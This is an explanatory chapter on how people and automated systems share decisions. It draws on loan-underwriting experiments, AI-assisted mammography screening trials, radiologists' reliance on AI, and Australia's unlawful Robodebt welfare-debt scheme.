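Many lenders go further than these employers and let software decide the clear cases. *Automated Loan Decisioning*, by the software vendor dotData, describes three queues. Software approves the applications in the green queue, which typically come from people with high credit scores and low debts relative to their income. It rejects those in the red queue, which have triggered a "knock-out" rule. The yellow queue goes to an underwriter, an employee who assesses the risk of a loan.

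Most underwriters can handle 80 to 120 applications a month, and reviewing a car loan typically costs $40 to $70, according to dotData, which has an interest in making manual work look expensive. Suppose a review costs $55 and a wrong decision costs the lender $1,100. Under Chow's rule, the software should then refer an application to an underwriter whenever it is less than 95 percent confident in its decision, assuming the underwriter is always right.

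Referral can also harm the applicant. The vendor notes that applications in the yellow queue often end in refusal or abandonment. Some of the people who give up would presumably have repaid, but the lender's records will not show them as wrongly refused.

### Software and underwriters compared

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting at a large US car lender. The lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and kept its underwriters. It then randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the software or a person. About two million applications produced roughly 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues.

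| | Human underwriters | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Default | About 23.5% | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Interest rate | | 0.44 percentage points higher |

The software earned the lender about 10 percent more profit per loan and reduced defaults by about 7 percent. Some of the extra profit probably came from borrowers paying higher interest. A regulator or a borrower might care more about the fall in defaults.

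*Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results became much worse while the software's stayed fairly stable. This casts doubt on the three-queue system, which sends difficult applications to people on the assumption that they will do better.

The underwriters' incentives seem to explain part of the gap. The lender required special permission and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers when a loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value, or $12,500 for a $10,000 car. Underwriters were competing with other lenders for loans from car dealers, so a risky loan just below that limit was easier to win.

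Human underwriters approved riskier borrowers just below the limit and charged them less than the software did. After three years, the default rate in that range was 8 percentage points (38 percent) lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'. If underwriters were stretching the rules to win business, the lender could improve their decisions by changing what it rewards.

The experiment compared people alone with software alone, as did the studies that followed Meehl's book, so it doesn't show whether human overrides would have improved the software's decisions.

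### When lenders know something the model does not

Costello, Down and Mehta tested overrides more directly in *Machine + Man* (2019). They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who deliver goods before collecting payment. Its model predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. This credit usually carries no interest, so the supplier's main decision is how much to allow.

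The researchers gave a random half of 428 lenders an on-screen slider, set to the model's recommended limit, which they could move up or down to reflect "expertise and private information". The other half saw the same kind of recommendation without a slider. The sample covered almost 500,000 borrowers from October 2018 to February 2019, including two months before the slider appeared.

The slider made it easier to override the model. Many lenders had to include Credit2B's report in the paperwork for each loan, and some needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report itself, so a lender could depart from the model and still submit the required document. Lenders without the slider could sometimes depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

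The gap between actual lending and the model's recommendations grew 18 percent more among lenders with the slider than in the comparison group. Lenders with the slider made small cuts for many customers and larger increases for a few, without lending more in total. They also shifted some lending away from the borrowers with the highest scores.

Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved relative to the comparison group's. But Costello and colleagues found the improvement in credit risk only among private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The model had little data on these firms, while a supplier might know them from years of dealings. For public companies and for private firms with social media accounts, extra discretion made no detectable difference.

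Discretion led to worse credit risk when several lenders were competing for the same customer. Those lenders also received more sales orders afterwards, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. That would be a mistake if the only goal were to avoid late payment, but the lenders might not see it as one. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales were worth the risk. The paper discloses that Costello sat on an advisory board for the company.

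More recent research suggests the same. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they used "soft" information, such as impressions that are hard to record in a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The company relied on people alone from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the research. It then put officers back in charge of the final decision.

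The instructions officers receive may also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations. Together with the slider experiment, this suggests that lenders should ask for overrides when officers have information of their own, and monitor overrides closely when officers gain from approving a loan.

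### Automation and racial gaps in small-business lending

Automation can also change who gets a loan even when it isn't used to predict risk. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, which provided about $800 billion in loans to US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications, but the government set the terms and guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had no reason to favour applicants with a lower risk of default.

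Lenders received far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve first. Some had automated tasks such as taking in applications and checking payrolls, while others relied on staff. The researchers used owners' names and locations to estimate their race.

Online fintech lenders, which had the most automated systems, made 17.4 percent of the loans but 53.6 percent of the loans to Black-owned firms. Much of this difference came from the kinds of firm they served. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and let lenders serve places where they had no branch, and both helped Black-owned firms.

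Banks that automated during the programme provide a better test. Before automating, they made 4.4 percent of their loans to Black-owned firms. That share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. The increase was still 4.3 points after the researchers adjusted for differences in the firms and loan sizes.

Howell and colleagues also looked at about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace, Lendio, had sent to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than similar firms to get a loan from a conventional lender, but there was no gap among applications sent to fintech lenders. Those sent to a conventional lender were also 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. The benefits of automation were larger in areas with more anti-Black prejudice, which suggests that reducing staff discretion reduced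 discrimination. The article discloses that one of the researchers works for a company that analyses financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data.

These results don't show that automating credit decisions will close a racial gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that government underwriting software is less likely to approve minority applicants, even though it does not use race. These applicants tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. Recorded risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, and other risk factors explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points.

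Automating loan paperwork can narrow a gap that comes from staff choosing whom to serve. Existing differences in applicants' finances still affect an automated risk decision, even if automation removes some prejudice from the final step.

### How a bank can audit overrides

Banks that use credit scores usually distinguish low-side overrides, which approve applicants below the cutoff, from high-side overrides, which refuse applicants above it. A bank can require a reason code for each override, such as "new job confirmed" or "undisclosed debt", and then compare results by reason, branch and underwriter. It can also check whether staff grant exceptions more readily to some racial groups than to others.

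The bank can judge approvals below the cutoff by whether the borrowers repay. Suppose it loses $5,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $600 when one repays. A group of loans then makes money only if fewer than about 10.7 percent default. Underwriters approve 200 applicants below the cutoff. The model predicts that 36 of them will default, and 24 (12 percent) do.

Only 12 percent of the loans the underwriters approved defaulted, compared with the 18 percent the model predicted, but the bank still lost $14,400 because 12 percent is above the break-even rate. An audit should therefore check both whether underwriters can identify better borrowers and whether they approve too many loans. If one reason code accounts for most of the good loans, the bank could allow overrides only for that reason, or add the information behind that code to the model.

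When underwriters refuse applicants who score above the cutoff, the bank has no record of whether they would have repaid. Suppose underwriters refuse 400 such applicants, and the model predicts that 6 percent of them would default. The bank cannot tell from its own records whether the underwriters spotted serious problems that the model missed or turned away hundreds of good customers. Some of these applicants will borrow elsewhere, and their credit histories provide some evidence, but they may get different terms from a lender that has different information about them.

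Approving a small random sample would give better evidence. If the bank lends to 40 of the 400 and 10 default, the underwriters were probably right to worry, and the test has cost $32,000. If only two default, the bank has made $12,800 and is probably refusing too many people. The sample must be random because underwriters would probably pick the safest applicants.

Forty loans are enough to detect a large difference, such as 25 percent against 6 percent, but not a small one. A bank should also leave out applicants it suspects of fraud and keep the loans small, since a default harms the borrower as well as the lender. The bank could test the cutoff itself in the same way, by approving a few applicants whom the software had refused automatically.

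Some banks also limit the share of decisions that staff may override. A limit keeps exceptions from replacing the policy, but it can block a good override because staff have already reached the month's limit. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, advised banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out. They said a model may need rebuilding if staff override it often or if the overrides consistently improve on its results.

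### Reasons for refusal

US lenders must also explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, and the stated reasons must be the ones that actually led to the decision.

The duty to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan applies whether software or an underwriter makes the decision. If an underwriter overrides an approval because she suspects an undisclosed debt, the notice should give that reason, not a short credit history that the model had already accepted. Accurate reason codes help applicants as well as auditors, because an applicant who knows about the suspected debt can show that she has paid it off. A later section covers the European ruling on credit scores and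 California's employment law.

### An admissions score that barely moved decisions

Some professionals give little weight to the particular score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, using slightly different past data, to predict whether the university would admit each applicant. Admissions officers saw a 1-to-10 score from one randomly chosen model.

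The models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants. Showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised these applicants' chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

Among applicants whose scores differed, about 4.0 percent were admitted when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 percent when they saw the higher one. The results rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. That is small in absolute terms, but because few applicants got in, an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore cannot show that the choice of model made no difference.

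The officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but disregarded small differences. The experiment's results fit both explanations. The results also don't show whether the officers' decisions were right, since a university may reasonably want many different things from the students it admits.

The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention. The score came with no recommended decision, and no applicant passed or failed because of it. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters that the score could not replace. Kentucky's bail judges, by contrast, received a recommended action.

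The choice of model would have mattered much more under a default, such as automatically rejecting everyone who scored below 7. An applicant with an 8 from one model and a 6 from the other would then have remained under consideration or been rejected depending on which model the university used. Before making a score the default, an institution can run several equally accurate models and have a person review the applicants on whom they disagree.

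## Breast screening in which AI decides how many doctors read a scan

Breast screening programmes can use an algorithm to decide how much human attention a case gets, while doctors still make the decisions about the patient's care. In a large Swedish trial, software scored each woman's mammogram, a set of X-ray images of her breasts. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and radiologists decided whether to call her back for tests.

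### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The two radiologists read independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for tests such as an ultrasound. At the study's 12 sites, the programme recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about six.

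Radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women, even though many countries are short of radiologists. Double reading also misses cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening detected only about 70 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), sent scans with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University. This resembles Chow's rule, except that it sorts scans by risk instead of uncertainty and a radiologist still reads every scan.

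Double reading of 100,000 scans takes 200,000 readings. If 10 percent of the scans get two readings and the rest get one, radiologists do 110,000 readings, a cut of 45 percent. A more cautious threshold that gave 20 percent of scans a second reading would still cut the total by 40 percent.

Fewer readings may free less staff time than these percentages suggest. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spent only 9 percent of their workdays in 2024 reading screening mammograms. A 45 percent cut in readings would free about 4 percent of their time, or roughly three full-time posts nationwide.

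In MASAI, the algorithm set the default number of readers for each scan. When a low score left only one radiologist, that radiologist could still recall the woman, but nobody would know what a second might have seen. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a workflow with a stronger default, in which radiologists recalled every woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless they identified an obvious false positive.

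### What the Swedish trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. They published the results in stages.

The first analysis covered 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists recalled 2.2 percent of women with AI and 2.0 percent without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups.

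A later analysis found that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44 percent less scan reading. These figures appear in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026), counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round.

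| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate, among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one, matter most for safety because they reveal false negatives. Radiologists using AI could find more cancers in total and still miss some dangerous ones that a second reader would have caught. Nobody knows on the day of screening which of the women sent home have cancer, but some of the missed cancers are diagnosed over the next two years. The number of interval cancers is not an exact count of mistakes, because some tumours appear or grow after the scan.

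The researchers would accept AI-supported reading as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, with about 82 cancers against 93. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported reading met the criterion, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. The trial was also too small to rule out an increase of nearly 18 percent, which would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

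The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers report them only as descriptive results.

The trial removed the second reader from most scans and also had AI mark suspicious areas, so the marks may have made up for some harm from losing the second reader. A third group with two readers and the marks would have separated the effects. The results also don't show whether AI-supported screening changes the number of women who die of breast cancer. Finding that out would take a larger and longer study.

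### Overrides in German screening

Eisemann and colleagues' study, known as PRAIM, followed 461,818 women in Germany's ordinary screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every scan, so the software did not set the number of readers. It tagged about 57 percent of scans as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these scans to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no assessment of the remaining scans.

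With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6 percent more than the 5.7 they found without it. They recalled about the same share of women either way.

This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the harder ones, partly because it had better viewing tools. Cancer was therefore more common among the scans they read without AI. The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this, and the detection rates before the correction were 6.4 and 6.0. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

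PRAIM also recorded what happened when radiologists and the software disagreed. The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 scans, and radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them. From this group, they recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how often those rejections were right.

Overriding the "normal" tag found far fewer cancers. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans had the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with about seven across the programme. About 94 of those 95 recalls were needless, so these overrides were worthwhile only if missing a cancer at that screening does at least 94 times as much harm as a needless recall. Many people would say that it does.

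The tag also affected how closely radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans without a tag or an alert. The tag is partly meant to save time on easy scans, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that it may exploit automation bias.

Radiologists can also reject most of the software's flags. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 scans for an extra check by senior readers. They overrode 96 percent of the flags and recalled only 55 women. They dismissed more than half of the flagged scans after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the software did not take into account. The extra checks were mostly quick, and they found 11 cancers that the programme would otherwise have missed.

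### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the women who have them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery and other treatment. Doctors usually can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so a higher detection rate is not always a benefit.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. In PRAIM, AI helped to find one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were DCIS. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Radiologists using AI found slightly fewer invasive cancers of the most aggressive grade.

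MASAI's results are more reassuring. The expert panel says most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. However, some small invasive cancers would never have caused harm.

Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Even if AI caused that whole fall, only about one in seven of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found before the next screening. It is still unclear whether the others would have been found at a later screening, when they could have been harder to treat, or would never have been found.

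Every additional cancer found raises sensitivity, even an overdiagnosed one, so the rise in sensitivity is not enough to show that AI finds dangerous cancers early. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would still have risen from 74 to about 78 percent. Later screening rounds would give better evidence, because if AI does find dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear in the AI group at the next round.

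### Clearing scans with no human reader

If two radiologists normally read each scan, a programme can cut its readings by at most half as long as someone still reads every scan. If software clears 57 percent of 100,000 scans by itself and two radiologists read each of the others, they do 86,000 readings instead of 200,000.

The reduction in reading depends on where the programme sets its threshold. An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, used 2,652 existing scans, which the software scored from 1 to 10. Clearing scans with a score of 5 or less would have cut reading by 47 percent but left 7 percent of the scans with cancer unread. Clearing only scores of 1 and 2 would have cut reading by 17 percent and left 1 percent of the scans with cancer unread.

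Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to simulate clearing every scan that the AI tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading it. Detection was still 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls were 15 percent lower. The simulation counts as missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in the tagged scans, but it cannot include any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

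*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a more direct test on 31,301 Spanish women. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba led the study, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Each woman's scan went through standard double reading and, in parallel, through a system in which AI cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

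The AI system reduced radiologists' workload by 64 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls by 14.8 percent, failing the trial's test for being no worse on that measure. Since detection and recalls rose by almost the same proportion, a recall was about as likely as before to find a cancer. Every woman also had a standard reading, so nobody's safety depended on the software alone. The trial therefore did not show what happens when there is no human reader to fall back on.

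In September 2026, Vara announced a CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the EU, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The certification covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read every scan that the software does not clear. Screening programmes do not have to adopt the software, and some national guidelines forbid it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

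Vara cites PRAIM as the main evidence, but two radiologists read every scan in that study. As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested a different use of the software from the one now approved. MASAI didn't test automatic clearing either, because its lowest-risk scans still had one reader. A programme that adopts automatic clearing should therefore introduce it in stages and compare interval cancers at sites that have switched with those at sites that haven't.

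### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better algorithm

Having AI clear some scans and leaving others to people may work better than having both judge the same scan. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, from an experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI's predictions and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Because many lung conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

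The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

The average hid two opposite effects. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made radiologists less accurate when the AI was unsure. To explain this, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

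log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion.

They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of the condition at 50 percent, while the AI puts it at 40 percent. The AI's figure looks like strong evidence because it implies six times the odds that the usual 10 percent does. With the estimated weights, she raises her own figure to about 61 percent. But she has already taken the shadow into account. If the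 AI usually gives 60 percent for shadows like this one, its 40 percent is a reason to lower her estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. Radiologists did better without the AI when it was unsure. They also took about 4 percent longer when they had its predictions. Even when the researchers weighted missed diagnoses extremely heavily, the best plan sent only about half of the cases to a radiologist, who worked without AI in most of them.

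The researchers say this advice holds unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, in which case the best plan would give them AI help in many more cases. The experiment used chest X-rays and an academic algorithm published in 2019, so its results may not apply to newer screening software.

MASAI's better results are consistent with the experiment, because MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists without it and did not test whether the AI would have done better alone. The software in PRAIM already partly avoids the problem, since it leaves uncertain scans unclassified and shows an alert only after the radiologist has made a first judgment.

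### Growing reliance and loss of skill

Radiologists may check software less carefully as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent.

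Like any override rate, these figures do not show which rejections were right. Patient deaths did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but many smaller errors could occur without affecting the death rate. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, so they may have had less time to disagree.

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested whether radiologists became worse at reading scans without AI. Their unaided skill would matter most if the software failed. Vara's monitoring system returns a site to full human reading when the site's results move outside set limits. If the software had been clearing 57 percent of scans, the site's radiologists would suddenly have 2.3 times as many to read. A programme that had cut its staff could not cope with that increase, even if its remaining radiologists were highly skilled.

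Reading a random sample of the cleared scans would help radiologists stay in practice but would be a poor way to find missed cancers. In PRAIM, radiologists found about 13 cancers per 100,000 "normal" scans. If software cleared 57,000 scans and radiologists checked 5 percent of them, they would expect to find fewer than one cancer. Matching all the cleared scans with later cancer diagnoses would be more informative.

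### Different women and different machines

An algorithm that works well on average may work less well for some women. In PRAIM, researchers grouped women by age, breast density and whether it was their first screening, and detection was 12 to 23 percent higher with AI in every group. Several of these estimates were imprecise enough that AI may not have improved detection in those groups. In MASAI, sensitivity was also higher with AI across ages and breast densities.

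*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and found no systematic differences in performance between demographic groups. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 working sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to adjust its threshold because the new data differed too much from the earlier scans.

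Equipment can also change the results. In the Spanish trial, AI increased recalls with ordinary digital mammography but not with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from several X-rays. PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers, so its overall findings apply more widely.

In a programme like MASAI, if scans from a new mammography machine received slightly lower AI scores, more women's scans would be read by only one doctor, even though nobody had decided to change the policy. A programme can catch this by tracking the share of each machine's scans that score above the threshold, and can return to double reading when that share changes without explanation.

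## Welfare debts issued without a human check

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to demand money from current and former welfare recipients, usually without an employee checking that they owed it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. Officials in Michigan and the Netherlands made related mistakes in the same decade.

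### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people with irregular work get help when they earn little. Recipients report these earnings to Centrelink, the welfare service. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the two records in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

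Suppose a woman is out of work and receives benefits for 13 fortnights. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Receiving it | Not claiming |
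| Real earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings she declared to Centrelink | A$0 | None required |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared earnings | A$1,000 | None |

She declared everything correctly, yet she now seems to have hidden A$13,000. Under a simplified rule, in which a A$500 payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$400 each fortnight and owes A$5,200. The department also added a 10 percent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, so she would get a demand for A$5,720.

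Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned a steady A$1,000 and hid it. But that person and the honest woman have the same annual total, so the total cannot show which of them cheated. Her employer could have prevented the error by reporting the exact dates she worked, because the software often averaged over the period the employer gave. However, employers only had to give the financial year. According to an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year differ.

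### Asking the recipient to disprove the debt

A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask questions, and for years the department had treated it as one. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, describes the older practice. Each year, compliance officers took about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, they required the employer to provide detailed pay records before raising any debt.

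Robodebt still used the mismatch to identify possible debts, but with most of the checking removed. The department sent a letter asking the recipient to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or her explanation did not satisfy the department, the software averaged her income and raised a debt. The default was now that she owed money unless she proved otherwise.

People found it hard to prove that a debt was wrong. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, and officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Even a truthful answer could produce a debt. The letter asked people to confirm their earnings for the year, and many did so because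 the total was correct, without being warned that the department would then average it.

The department also treated silence as confirmation of the debt. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. If people who owe nothing fail to reply as often as people who owe money, say 60 percent of the time, a missing reply is no evidence of a debt.

The department had reason to expect many people not to reply, because only about 40 percent made contact in its 2015 pilots. The inquiry concluded that about 60 percent of the planned cases would therefore end in probably inaccurate debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead and sent 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the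 online version of the scheme.

The department then collected the money by reducing benefits, taking tax refunds and hiring debt collectors. It recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people.

### Why warnings and lost cases did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved it without new legislation.

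The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the inquiry and found that two of them, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission cleared the other four people. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

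After being misled, the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the software's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited that report whenever journalists, academics or welfare groups said the scheme was unlawful.

Front-line staff had warned managers as well. In January 2017, a Centrelink employee told a journalist that the system was producing wrong debts and that officers were not allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. Within 15 minutes, the responsible minister dictated a response that did not address the wrong debts. Senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, so a wrong debt counted as a success unless somebody overturned it.

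Recipients could also ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent review body, to reconsider a debt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted it. The department therefore lost on averaging in 79 percent of these decisions, but there was only about one such decision for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

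When the department lost a case, it corrected that person's debt but kept using averaging. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions, so other recipients could not use them. The department could have appealed to a higher level, which usually published its decisions, but chose not to. One internal recommendation in May 2018 was against appealing because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Officials also pointed out that some tribunal members had accepted averaging, and they did not tell the head of the department about the decisions that rejected it.

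The department avoided clear answers elsewhere too. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice said the law did not allow averaging, and officials never had it finalised. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Software can be corrected centrally, but that doesn't help if officials treat each legal loss as a problem with one file.

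### Refunds and compensation

In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. In November, the government settled another recipient's case, and the Federal Court declared that averaging alone was not a sufficient basis for her debt. The department emailed staff that they would need additional proof. The New Daily (2019) reported that staff would now have to look for more information even if a person did not respond. This moved the burden of proof back to the department. In 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

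A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in 2022. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the department had failed to follow the law when calculating income, and it criticised outside bodies for failing to intervene. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money, but these deaths had not led officials to review the scheme as a whole.

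In 2021, a court approved a A$112 million class action settlement. The Royal Commission then published documents supporting a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. This led to a second settlement, which provides another A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved it in June 2026. The two settlements total A$587 million, not counting refunds.

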